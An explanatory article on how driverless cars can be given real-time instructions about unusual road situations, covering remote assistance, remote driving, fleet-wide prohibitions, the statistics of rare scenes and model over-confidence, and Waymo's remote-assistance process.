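# Can a driverless car be given real-time instructions about unusual road situations?

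## What does it mean to instruct a driverless car while it is on the road?

A driverless car is a road vehicle that steers, brakes and accelerates without a person at the wheel. The hardware and software that drive it are called its automated driving system, or ADS. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla run driverless taxis in American cities, and Aurora runs driverless trucks. On most trips the car needs nothing from outside except a destination. Occasionally its software misreads a scene or cannot resolve it, and a person may have to tell the car which lane the cones close, whether it may cross a solid line, or that the street ahead is shut. Instructing a driverless car means influencing how it drives with a message of this kind, during the same trip or, for the slowest messages, on a later one.

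### How the car drives itself

An ADS works in a loop. Sensors (cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) feed a perception stage that locates and labels the objects around the car. A prediction stage estimates where each object will go next. The planner uses those estimates to choose the car's path and speed, and controllers turn that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* reports that Zoox's software predicts about eight seconds ahead and recalculates its predictions every tenth of a second. At 30 mph, the car travels about 1.3 metres between recalculations.

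The car keeps sensing, planning and acting while a message is on its way, so an instruction always describes a slightly outdated scene. The instruction can enter the driving system by correcting the output of perception, widening or narrowing the planner's options, giving the planner a path, or bypassing the planner and operating the controls directly.

Most of the vocabulary for instructing a driverless car comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It divides driving into three tiers: strategic decisions about whether, when and where to go; tactical manoeuvres such as overtaking or changing lanes; and operational tasks, the split-second corrections that hold a car in its lane. The "dynamic driving task" includes only the tactical and operational tiers, so a passenger who types in a new destination is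 not driving.

SAE International sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. In a Level 3 car, the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the ADS does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, areas, hours and weather its makers designed it for. A Level 5 ADS has no such limits. A car's level reflects what the manufacturer intends, and no complete set of tests can confirm it.

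When a Level 4 car cannot or should not go on, it brings itself to a safe, stable stop, which the standard calls a "minimal risk condition". It may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. An unusual situation does not by itself put the car outside its domain; in one of the standard's examples, a car meets unannounced roadworks well within it. In theory, then, a Level 4 car should never need outside help to stay safe, only to get going again. But a taxi stopped in a live lane obstructs everyone behind it, including ambulances, so its operator has good reason to want it moving.

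### Five kinds of instruction

A person can give the car a fact, a permission, a proposed path, a control command or a standing prohibition. These messages differ in how much of the driving the person takes over and how long they stay in force.

A remote worker can give the car a fact that it failed to perceive and leave the decisions to the car's planner. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones. The car sends a remote worker a question about which lane the cones close, then uses the answer to make its own plan. A wrong fact can misdirect the car as surely as a wrong command, even though supplying facts seems the mildest form of instruction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in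 Austin that passed a loading school bus after a remote worker wrongly answered a question about the bus's signals.

A permission lifts a constraint on the car without adding to its picture of the world. Evidence on how companies use permissions comes from letters that seven operators sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the remote worker to the dispatcher who advises a human truck driver. May Mobility writes more specifically that its staff can approve driving choices the vehicle has proposed that fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. In practice, remote workers often give facts and permissions together. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the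 car to proceed.

With a proposed path, the person also chooses the manoeuvre. Motional's reply mentions two successive lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Researchers have built several versions. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes waypoint guidance, in which the operator sets points on the road. The car's planner tries to follow the resulting line while monitoring its surroundings, so the car may stray from the line somewhat. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) favours collaborative planning, in which the operator works directly with the car's planner and the planner computes the new course. According to the paper, this method demands less mental effort from the operator, reduces the danger from the operator's mistakes and tolerates a poor network better.

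A control command bypasses the car's planner. In the simplest form that *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) covers, the operator watches video from the car and sends back steering and speed commands, usually with a steering wheel and pedals. According to Tesla's reply, its operators do this only in rare cases, after every other measure has failed. They can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants access, and the car will then go no faster than 10 mph.

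A standing prohibition bars every car in the fleet from an area or street until it lapses. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a legal form of this, in which local emergency officials may declare a temporary "do not enter" zone. Driverless cars must stay out of the zone, and any already inside must leave. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the ban lasts for the period the official names, or for an extension of it.

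### Remote assistance and remote driving

SAE International defines remote assistance as "information or advice" that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant helps only when such a situation arises, and the automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire driving task throughout, even if the assistant gives it revised goals. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents answer single requests. In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs part or all of the driving task in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed.

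Giving the car facts or permission therefore counts as assistance, while sending it control commands counts as driving. A standing prohibition is neither, because the standard classifies route selection as fleet management.

Whether a remote person drives a car or only instructs it can determine the car's level of automation. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives the example of a passing manoeuvre. The car is Level 3 if a remote person drives it through the manoeuvre, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. A bystander might see no difference, because the level depends on whether the design relies on the remote person. A Level 4 car may still have a remote driver for some purposes. J3016 includes a campus delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure and then returns home under remote control. It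 remains Level 4 because it reached the safe stop unaided. SAE International also rejects the inference that a car below Level 4 is unsafe.

The difference between driving a car remotely and advising it matters in practice because of delay. A remote driver who sees the road late also steers late. According to the *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, someone who proposes waypoints can work over a slower link because the car makes the final decision. The Miami Herald reports that California's new rules set licensing, permit and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants.

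Sending a car a path can count as either remote driving or remote assistance. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* classes it as remote driving when the operator fixes the full trajectory and the car only follows it. But J3016's examples of assistance include a person who supplies "a new pathway" around a construction zone. The most workable test is probably whether the car's own planner can depart from the path it receives.

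Some critics think the distinction is a distraction. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and assistant together are acceptably safe. The companies respond that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that claim.

### Who can give an instruction, and how fast

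Instructions reach the car through five channels, at very different speeds. Waymo told the senator that a remote agent's advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after the car requests it. Routing changes take minutes. An amended version of the California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, the bill behind the "do not enter" zones, gives a manufacturer two minutes after receiving an official's message to direct its cars away (the limit applies to the order, not to the cars' departure). Software updates are the slowest. According to NTSB's dates, the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo cars and school buses on 17 October 2025, and 54 days later Waymo notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

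The times for passengers and people on the road in the table are rough estimates from the speed of the driving loop.

| Who instructs | What they can send | Time to take effect | May the car refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | A request to stop, a new destination | Seconds | Not the stop itself, but the ADS chooses how and where |
| Person on the road | A fact, a permission or a rough path, by gesture, voice or sign | Under a second to a few seconds, if the software recognises the signal | Not a police officer's lawful order, though the software may miss or misread it |
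| Remote assistant | A fact, a permission or a proposed path; a control command where the company allows remote driving | Seconds for advice, fractions of a second for each control command | Yes, by the companies' account |
| Fleet operator, through maps and routing | A standing prohibition, facts about the road | Minutes | No |
| Engineers, through a software update | New general behaviour | Weeks | No, since the update changes the software that would do the refusing |

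Suppose a storm brings down a tree across a two-lane street. The trunk blocks the right lane, and the crown, mostly twigs and leaves, lies over the left. A Level 4 taxi with one passenger approaches. Its perception system detects a large object from kerb to kerb, its planner finds no path that is both clear and legal, and the car stops ten metres short of the tree.

The passenger can see that a careful driver would cross the centre line and roll over the twigs, but has almost no way to tell the car. Under J3016, a passenger plays no part in operating the vehicle. Some cars may have an emergency stop lever, but that doesn't help when the car has already stopped. In a Tesla taxi, the passenger could talk to a remote operator over the car's audio link, and the operator would then pass the information to the car.

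A neighbour who walks into the road and beckons a driverless car through on the left is giving it permission to pass and a rough path. The software has to work out both from camera images by detecting the person and his arm and interpreting the gesture. SAE International does not count him as a remote driver. It treats a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that a stop sign should be ignored the same way, because both people merely create conditions for the automated driving system to sense. The car can move almost at once if the software recognises the neighbour's gesture and takes it into account, but otherwise the gesture has no effect.

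Meanwhile, the car has sent a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the tree through the car's cameras. She can confirm that there are only twigs on the left side, allow the car to cross the centre line, or draw a path through the left lane. The ADS should check her input against its current sensor data and wait if a cyclist is coming the other way. If the car still classifies the twigs as solid and doesn't move, a company that allows remote driving could have her steer it past at low speed, making her a remote driver for those few metres. Other companies would send someone to fetch the car.

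None of this helps the next taxi, three minutes behind, so the operator marks the street as closed on the fleet's shared map, and the routing software sends later cars another way. The closure cannot get the first car past the tree, and it keeps the fleet out even after the street is clear, until somebody remembers to lift it.

The engineers want the software to handle fallen trees in general. They can add this recording and similar ones to the data they use to train and test the software, and some weeks later send the fleet a version that is better at telling foliage from timber. Motional reported a gain of this type in its reply. Stationary unusual obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now, which the company attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. These figures are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show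 how far the total number has fallen.

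## Why are rare road situations hard for the car to recognise and plan for?

The taxi in front of the fallen tree stopped and asked for help, which is a mild failure. Rare scenes can be more dangerous when the software doesn't detect anything unusual. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that a scene is an "edge case" if it is missing or scarce in the training data, the recorded examples from which the software learned. A scene can therefore be an edge case for the car even if it looks ordinary to people on the street. His examples include heavy parkas in summer and, if the training drives avoided roadworks, high-visibility vests.

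### Three ways to get a scene wrong

The software may fail to perceive an object at all. Koopman recalls that his team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training included neither rain nor construction zones. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-shuttle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Perception can also fail even when a sensor locates an object correctly. In March 2023 a car from the robotaxi company Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised the regulator NHTSA on safety, recounts Cruise's explanation in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. A model had estimated where the rear of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus, and it rejected the lidar data that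 had located the bus correctly.

The software may also detect every object but miss what they mean together. A stop sign on a fixed pole means the car should stop, give way and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A school bus's stop sign applies only when its arm is extended, and a crossing guard's paddle means nothing when it hangs at her side. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign can look much like the construction worker. As Koopman says, any respectable training set contains signs, poles and pedestrians, so the difficulty lies in interpreting the combination.

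A car can also recognise a situation correctly and still do the wrong thing because its planner gives more weight to another goal, such as making progress or clearing a blocked lane. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a possible case from Atlanta. A Waymo car came out of a side street towards a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side while children were getting off. The software may have recognised the signals and then given more weight to another goal, but a car that had stopped only for a large obstacle, without recognising the signals, would have behaved the same way. Only the car's internal records could show which happened.

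The same instruction cannot fix every kind of failure. A remote assistant who reports that a school bus's stop arm is out gives the car information it lacks if it failed to detect the arm or didn't understand what it meant. If the planner already had that information and gave it too little weight, the message changes nothing, and the car needs a standing prohibition or new software.

### The arithmetic of the long tail

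If a car meets a certain situation once in *m* miles on average, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of not meeting it in *n* miles is (1 − 1/*m*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*n*/*m*) when *m* is large. If the situation arises once in 10 million miles and a fleet has driven 20 million, the exponent is −2, so there is a 13.5 per cent chance that no car in the fleet has met it.

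NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, the fleet would meet a situation that arises once in 10 million miles about every five weeks. By March 2026, Waymo (2026) was reporting over four million miles a week, which halves the interval. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to meet such a situation about 27 times, so it is almost certainly no longer new to Waymo. A situation that arises once in a billion miles still has a 76 per cent chance of being new.

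Events that rare are a problem because there are so many different kinds. A single kind would hardly matter. The effect of the number of kinds can be seen by comparing two hypothetical worlds, in both of which a car meets some rare situation every 10,000 miles.

| | 1,000 kinds, each once in 10 million miles | 100,000 kinds, each once in a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds still unseen after 20 million miles | 135 | 98,000 |
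| Distance between never-seen kinds at that point | 74,000 miles | 10,200 miles |
| Kinds still unseen after 271.3 million miles | Almost certainly none | 76,000 |
| Distance between never-seen kinds at that point | Not applicable | 13,100 miles |

In the left-hand world, engineers can wait for each situation to turn up and then fix it. In the right-hand world, they have made little progress after 271 million miles, and at four million miles a week the fleet would still meet about 300 new situations a week. Koopman made this argument, without these numbers, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He warned that if the distribution of surprises has a heavy enough tail, a "drive/fail/fix" process may never make the cars acceptably safe.

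Nobody knows which of the two worlds real roads resemble more. The best published count comes from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for which Waymo researchers searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual scenes, using hand-written rules and a model that interprets images and text. The search returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, leaving roughly 0.03 per cent of the total, or one mile in 3,100. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would cover about 1,300 such miles every week, so unusual scenes would be routine for the fleet as a whole. But the figure counts miles, not distinct kinds of situation, so it doesn't show which column of the table is closer to reality. It may also be too low, because the search relied partly on labels from automatic detection and tracking software, and the rules could have missed scenes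 that the software misread.

The formula also wrongly assumes that miles are interchangeable. A fleet gains no experience of snow in Phoenix, however many miles it drives there. Encounters with rare situations also cluster, because a power cut can put out every traffic light in a district at once. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman on what happens when all the cars share one computer driver. If 98 per cent of vehicles cope with a dead traffic light, 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 will not, all on the same evening.

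Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high a system's failure rate could be when it has not yet failed. If the system has come through *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure probability is the value *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A car that has behaved correctly at 100 stopped school buses may therefore still fail at up to 3 in 100. Showing that it fails at fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

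The rule also applies to miles. If a company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a particular type of accident, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the accident happens less than once in 90 million miles. But Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to RAND, an American research institute, so even at one accident per 90 million miles there would be about 33,000 a year.

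The rule also holds only if the system stays the same, and companies keep changing their software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that Waymo's school-bus violations are a problem either way. If they were new in autumn 2025, different software had driven the earlier miles, so those miles couldn't predict how the new version would behave. If they were old, the cars had driven millions of miles without anyone acting on the violations. NHTSA leaned towards the second explanation. It had only one media report, but it inferred from the miles driven and its contacts with Waymo that the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents was "high".

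### Why a few examples teach so little

After a car meets a rare situation, its software still has to learn from it, and *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains why that is hard. A neural network learns by repeated small corrections. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out for each one which change to the network would improve its performance, and applies the average. Suppose one example in a million shows a dangerous situation and the network learns nothing about it from the rest. With 1,000 examples to a batch, about 999 in every 1,000 batches contain no dangerous situation, and the remaining one abruptly changes the direction of the corrections.

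Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. Let *r* be the rarity of the dangerous examples, defined as minus the base-10 logarithm of their share of the data. The variance of the estimated correction is then at least 10^*r* times what it would be if only the dangerous examples contributed. If one example in a million is dangerous, *r* is 6, so the variance is at least a million times as large and the typical error at least a thousand times as large. The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that the size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether the example is dangerous. Liu and Feng defend the second assumption mainly for the start of training, so the factor is better taken as a guide to scale than as a measurement.

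They also report that common examples in safety-critical perception often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for rebalancing data work only for ratios below about a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

Liu and Feng also object to the phrase "long tail". They argue that rarity in a world with so many variables is enough to make training fail, so it hardly matters whether the distribution has a long tail. That seems right about training but less so about planning a company's work. An engineer deciding whether another hundred million miles will help needs to know how many kinds of situation are left, which depends on the tail.

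### Act, wait or ask

A driverless car's training cannot cover every situation, so its software needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Perception software gives each label a score, such as 0.97 for "stop sign", and prediction software can draw a region where it expects a pedestrian to be in two seconds. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Separate monitors check whether the incoming data resemble the training data, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a monitor should watch the sensor data, the context, the flow of data, the model and its outputs. Context matters in the case of the worker with the stop sign because every object in the scene is familiar, so a monitor that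 looks only for strange objects would not raise an alarm.

If the car can estimate the probability that proceeding would be a violation, the simplest sensible rule is to proceed only if that probability, multiplied by the penalty for a violation, is below the penalty for waiting. In an invented example, penalties are measured in seconds of delay. Illegally passing a stopped vehicle has a penalty of 10,000, to reflect the danger, and waiting for the scene to clear has a penalty of 30. The car should then go only if the probability of a violation is below 30/10,000, or 0.3 per cent. If the estimate is 0.1 per cent, the average penalty for going is 10 and the car goes, but at 2 per cent it is 200 and the car stays.

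The car can also ask an assistant. Suppose the assistant answers in 10 seconds and wrongly approves one real violation in 100. If the car estimates a 2 per cent chance that going would be a violation, the penalty for asking is 10 for the delay plus 2 for the assistant's possible mistake (0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000), or 12 in total. The penalty is 30 for waiting and 200 for going, so the car should ask. If the assistants are busy and an answer takes a minute, the penalty for asking rises to 62 and the car should wait.

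Whether the car should wait or ask depends largely on what happens while it waits. A school bus will drive off, so waiting does little harm, but a fallen tree stays where it is, and the delay grows until asking becomes the better choice. In the middle of a junction, even a short stop can be dangerous. IEEE Spectrum describes a Cruise robotaxi that, in June 2022, began a feasible left turn between two cars and then braked hard halfway through because its software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn. The Prius went straight on and hit it, and people in both cars were hurt. A rule that treats stopping as harmless would have recommended the same manoeuvre.

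The rule also shows how a car can perceive a situation correctly and still make the wrong choice. If the engineers set the penalty for the violation at 1,000 instead of 10,000, the same 2 per cent estimate gives an expected penalty of 20, which is below 30, and the car drives past. Many planners do no explicit calculation of this kind because they learn their behaviour from examples, but their choices still imply some weighting of delay against danger.

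Cummings's more basic objection is that the systems cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough to act on. If she is right, the probability used in the rule is unreliable in the very scenes where the rule is needed.

### Sure and wrong

Whether a car asks for help depends on its confidence, and whether it needs help depends on its accuracy. The two can come apart:

| | The software reads the scene correctly | The software misreads the scene |
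|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | The car drives on and needs no help | The car drives on, makes the mistake and never asks |
| **Unsure** | The car waits or asks, and loses some time | The car waits or asks, and a person may catch the mistake |

Remote assistance cannot help in the top right-hand cell, because no request reaches the assistant. Suppose that a fleet meets 1,000 unusual scenes, misreads 50 and is unsure in 40 of those. The assistants get a chance to correct 40 mistakes, but the other ten do not appear in the record of requests. A fall in requests is therefore hard to interpret, because the software could have become either better or more confident.

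Making the car ask questions more readily moves scenes from the top row to the bottom row. It also produces more needless questions, and each one is another chance for a wrong answer, such as the one that preceded the school-bus violation in Austin.

Koopman thinks a driverless car will often misread an unfamiliar situation without noticing, because machine learning "tends to be over-confident" in such situations, and he calls the problem far from solved. Recent experiments mostly support his view. *SUPER-AD* (2025) examines end-to-end planners, in which one network turns sensor data directly into a driving plan. It reports a persistent gap between their confidence and their accuracy, and gives examples in which over-confident predictions mislead the planner. Such planners have no mechanism to detect that a scene is ambiguous or to compensate for it.

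Over-confident predictions can make a car appear to drive better than it does. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) tested the same type of planner with two prediction models, HAICU and Trajectron++. Only HAICU passes on the perception system's uncertainty about what kind of object it has detected. Over short stretches, the planner made more progress with Trajectron++ because that model missed risks, such as that a car behind might turn right, so the planner did not hold back. With Trajectron++, the planner also came closer to collisions and moved more jerkily. Over long stretches, HAICU gave the best overall score.

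Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *ELLIPSE* (2026) tests a model that predicts waypoints for a motion planner and draws a region around each point that should contain the true position 90 per cent of the time. When the model was calibrated only on ordinary data and tested on deliberately difficult data, the regions contained the true position 61 to 73 per cent of the time. Calibrating with artificially varied data raised this to between 87 and 90 per cent without retraining the underlying model, but the regions grew, the smallest from 0.06 to 0.22 square metres and the largest from 0.72 to 1.57. A planner that must keep clear of larger regions has less room to drive in.

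A planner with less room to move sometimes has to wait, as *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found using recordings of real pedestrians. Planners reached their goal more often when the predictor's confidence was well calibrated, and they did so by taking longer detours or letting people pass first. Predictors with a smaller average error did not necessarily produce better plans. Modest improvements in calibration brought no noticeable gain in some tests, so a developer cannot count on every partial fix to help.

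Another approach uses a second system to check the first. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) aims to detect when an object detector has missed something that matters for safety. This could help because a detector does not report objects it has failed to find. But the second system also has to learn from examples, in this case examples of failures, which are even rarer.

All this work uses research models. It makes over-confidence plausible as a general weakness, but doesn't measure how often a commercial robotaxi makes a wrong judgement with high confidence.

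### Can engineers exhaust the tail?

Koopman argues against fixing situations one by one for two reasons. First, there are practically infinitely many of them, because the right behaviour depends on combinations of ordinary things and on local knowledge, such as road closures for foot races, families walking to worship on a Friday evening, or the chaos outside a school on the first day of term. Second, a fix may not work. He suspects, though he says this is speculation, that end-to-end learning makes sophisticated behaviour easier to obtain but bad behaviour harder to remove, because engineers must guess which new examples will correct it.

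The combinations multiply quickly. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a new problem. Such a car has about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six. The post gives the number as 100^6, or a trillion, because it counts each set again for every order in which its subsystems can be listed. Nobody could check even 1.2 billion sets by hand, although most would presumably never cause trouble.

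Cummings adds that the world changes after training ends. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of a fleet that moves to a city with different buses, where a model that used to recognise buses well begins to fail. A car may even behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she goes further and calls neural networks "nondeterministic by design". That description fits chatbots, which pick their words partly at random, better than networks in general, many of which give the same output for the same input. The distinction may matter little on the road, because the input is never exactly the same twice.

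*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) extends the criticism to safety standards. Under these standards, a company identifies hazards and reduces the risk from each. This approach took shape when a human was there to supervise the vehicle and deal with anything the company had not identified.

Recent events give the critics some support. Koopman counts two failed attempts by Waymo to fix how its cars behave at school buses. In November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, as the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). School buses and roadworks are common, and by then Waymo had long known about both problems.

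Koopman's definition of an edge case weakens his argument, however. He holds that any mistake by a car without an equipment defect is an edge case "by definition", because the software must have had too little training for it. If so, his claim that edge cases will never run out means only that the cars will never be perfect, which nobody disputes. His more useful question is whether companies can catch enough situations for the public to accept the remaining risk. He thinks they are easily a decade away from doing so, if they ever can.

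Developers answer that a good model can generalise to situations it has not seen. People learn to drive in less than 100 hours, as Liu and Feng point out, and manage unfamiliar scenes using what they know about the world. Kannan (2026), writing for Motional in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, argues that end-to-end training, together with models that combine vision, language and action, can bring some of that common sense to driving. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents two tools, Meteor and Genario, that use generative AI to find rare failures and turn them into targeted training. Both companies are describing their own products. Independent evidence is less encouraging, at least for models that reason in words. One benchmark study is titled *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026).

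The companies' stronger evidence is their overall record. Waymo calculates that in 170 million miles of driving, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same conditions. The analysis is the company's own, but such a large advantage would be hard to explain if rare situations were causing serious harm every week. A car can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average even if most rare situations remain unsolved. By the rule of three, though, 170 million miles provide little evidence about a hazard that arises once in 100 million miles.

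### Rare scenes made to order

When real driving yields too few rare scenes, engineers can try to simulate them. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data alongside camera images, so that the driving software receives simulated scenes in the same form as data from its real sensors. Because Genie 3 learned from far more than Waymo's own recordings, the model can simulate things no Waymo car has met. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

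Engineers can control a scene in three ways, each suited to testing one of the three failures. They can use a written prompt to change the weather or create a whole scene, which tests whether the software perceives a strange object. They can edit the layout of the road, the traffic signals and the other road users to vary the context that gives a sign its meaning. They can also test how the planner ranks its goals by replaying a recorded drive with different driving, for example to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.

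The announcement gives no figure for how much this improves the driving. Simulation alone also may not close the gap. Somebody has to think of a scene before typing the prompt, and an elephant comes to mind more easily than a pedestrian leaning on a stop sign. The generated scene doesn't specify how the car should respond. Simulating a flood can show that the car handles it, but not how often floods occur.

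How often a situation occurs matters because a company has to decide what to test. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that when tests are chosen at random, nearly all of them may be of safe cases. Concentrating on dangerous cases saves effort, but the tester must then correct for having chosen them, and Liu and Feng report that common methods for doing so become very inefficient in complex scenes.

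Simulators now model the behaviour of other drivers more realistically. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits one mathematical curve to both ordinary and extreme driving behaviour, and reports that simulations based on it produce crash rates per million miles consistent with recorded statistics. This helps with simulating reckless overtaking and sudden braking, but not unusual objects such as disco balls.

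Even judging a car's response to a rare scene is difficult, because there may be several good responses and the recorded driver chose only one. Xu and colleagues therefore asked experts to score, from 0 to 10, three possible five-second paths for each critical moment, and then measured how closely a planner's path matches the preferred ones. Their public dataset has 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each, including a flock of birds and a falling scooter. However, the scenes are recordings, so they don't change in response to the planner's choice and can't show what happens after a wrong decision. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* regards that as the decisive test, because the system then has to detect its mistake, make a new plan and contain the danger. The survey also warns that a generated scene can look right but violate the laws of physics or the limits of the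 sensors, and training on such a scene may make the software worse.

Koopman sees the industry's reliance on remote assistants as an admission that it has failed to solve the heavy tail of rare situations, though he doesn't object to using them if it is safe. He asks whether an assistant can understand an unfamiliar scene in time, since a complex one may take tens of seconds or longer, and whether the company can give the assistant enough control to resolve it.

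## How does a remote assistant instruct the car, and how quickly?

Koopman's doubts about how much time and control a remote assistant has are easiest to examine at Waymo, because it has described its procedure in the most detail. It did so first in *Fleet response* and then in a February 2026 letter from its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, to Senator Markey. Both are the company's own accounts of how the system should work.

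### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo taxi reaches roadworks where a row of cones runs diagonally across two lanes and might close either one. The car's software sends a request for help. McNamara writes that it does this when a scene is ambiguous and more context might be useful, even if the car could confidently continue alone. Some requests are unrelated to the road, such as a check that the cabin is empty or clean.

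Waymo's remote assistants wait in a shared pool, and the system passes each request to a free assistant certified for that type of question. Nobody at Waymo is watching the taxi when it sends the request. According to Waymo, the assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and she can rewind the video. Comparing the two views should help her find the problem. If the video shows a cone that is missing from the three-dimensional picture, the software has failed to detect it. If both views show every cone, the problem is probably how the software interprets them.

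Some questions need only a yes or no from the remote assistant. When the question is which lane the cones close, she can mark that lane as closed and let the car find its own way past, or ask it to use a particular lane. In the most complex scenes, she can propose a path.

The car keeps working on the problem while the remote assistant looks. A van ahead may drive through and show which lane is open, or a worker may come back and straighten the cones. McNamara writes that the car resolves "a vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers.

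If her answer arrives first, the car compares it with what its sensors detect at that moment. McNamara describes a video in which a Waymo car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it merge back into the road, and it does. A single obstacle can take more than one exchange. When the car has moved on, the assistant returns to the pool, so if the car gets stuck again nearby, its next question may go to a different assistant.

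If no answer comes, the car continues with the information it has, and may find a way through or stay where it is. If it cannot keep a stable connection, its software is designed to find a safe place to pull over. As a last resort, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive the car away. Aurora has a formal safety requirement that a missing reply, whatever the reason, should not affect the safety of its trucks. A truck that received no reply would respond with a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

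### Which bad answers can the car reject?

Zoox gives the strongest of the seven companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It promises in its letter that its taxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the assistant had been looking at an outdated picture.

This check works best in cases like the cyclist's, where the car's own sensors can detect a bicycle in the proposed path and give the software an independent reason to wait. It is much weaker when the car needs help interpreting what something means. The taxi requested help with the cones because its software could not determine which lane they closed. If the assistant names the wrong lane and nothing is standing in it, the path looks safe to the software.

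Accepting the assistant's answer also makes statistical sense. Suppose that assistants are right 99 times in 100, and that the software puts the chance that the right-hand lane is closed at 30 per cent. If the assistant says that the lane is open, the software should lower its estimate to about 0.4 per cent. For closure to remain more likely than not, the initial estimate would have to be above 99 per cent, and a car with an estimate that high would seldom need to ask. Engineers could require answers from more than one person where a mistake would be especially dangerous, but the car would then have to wait longer.

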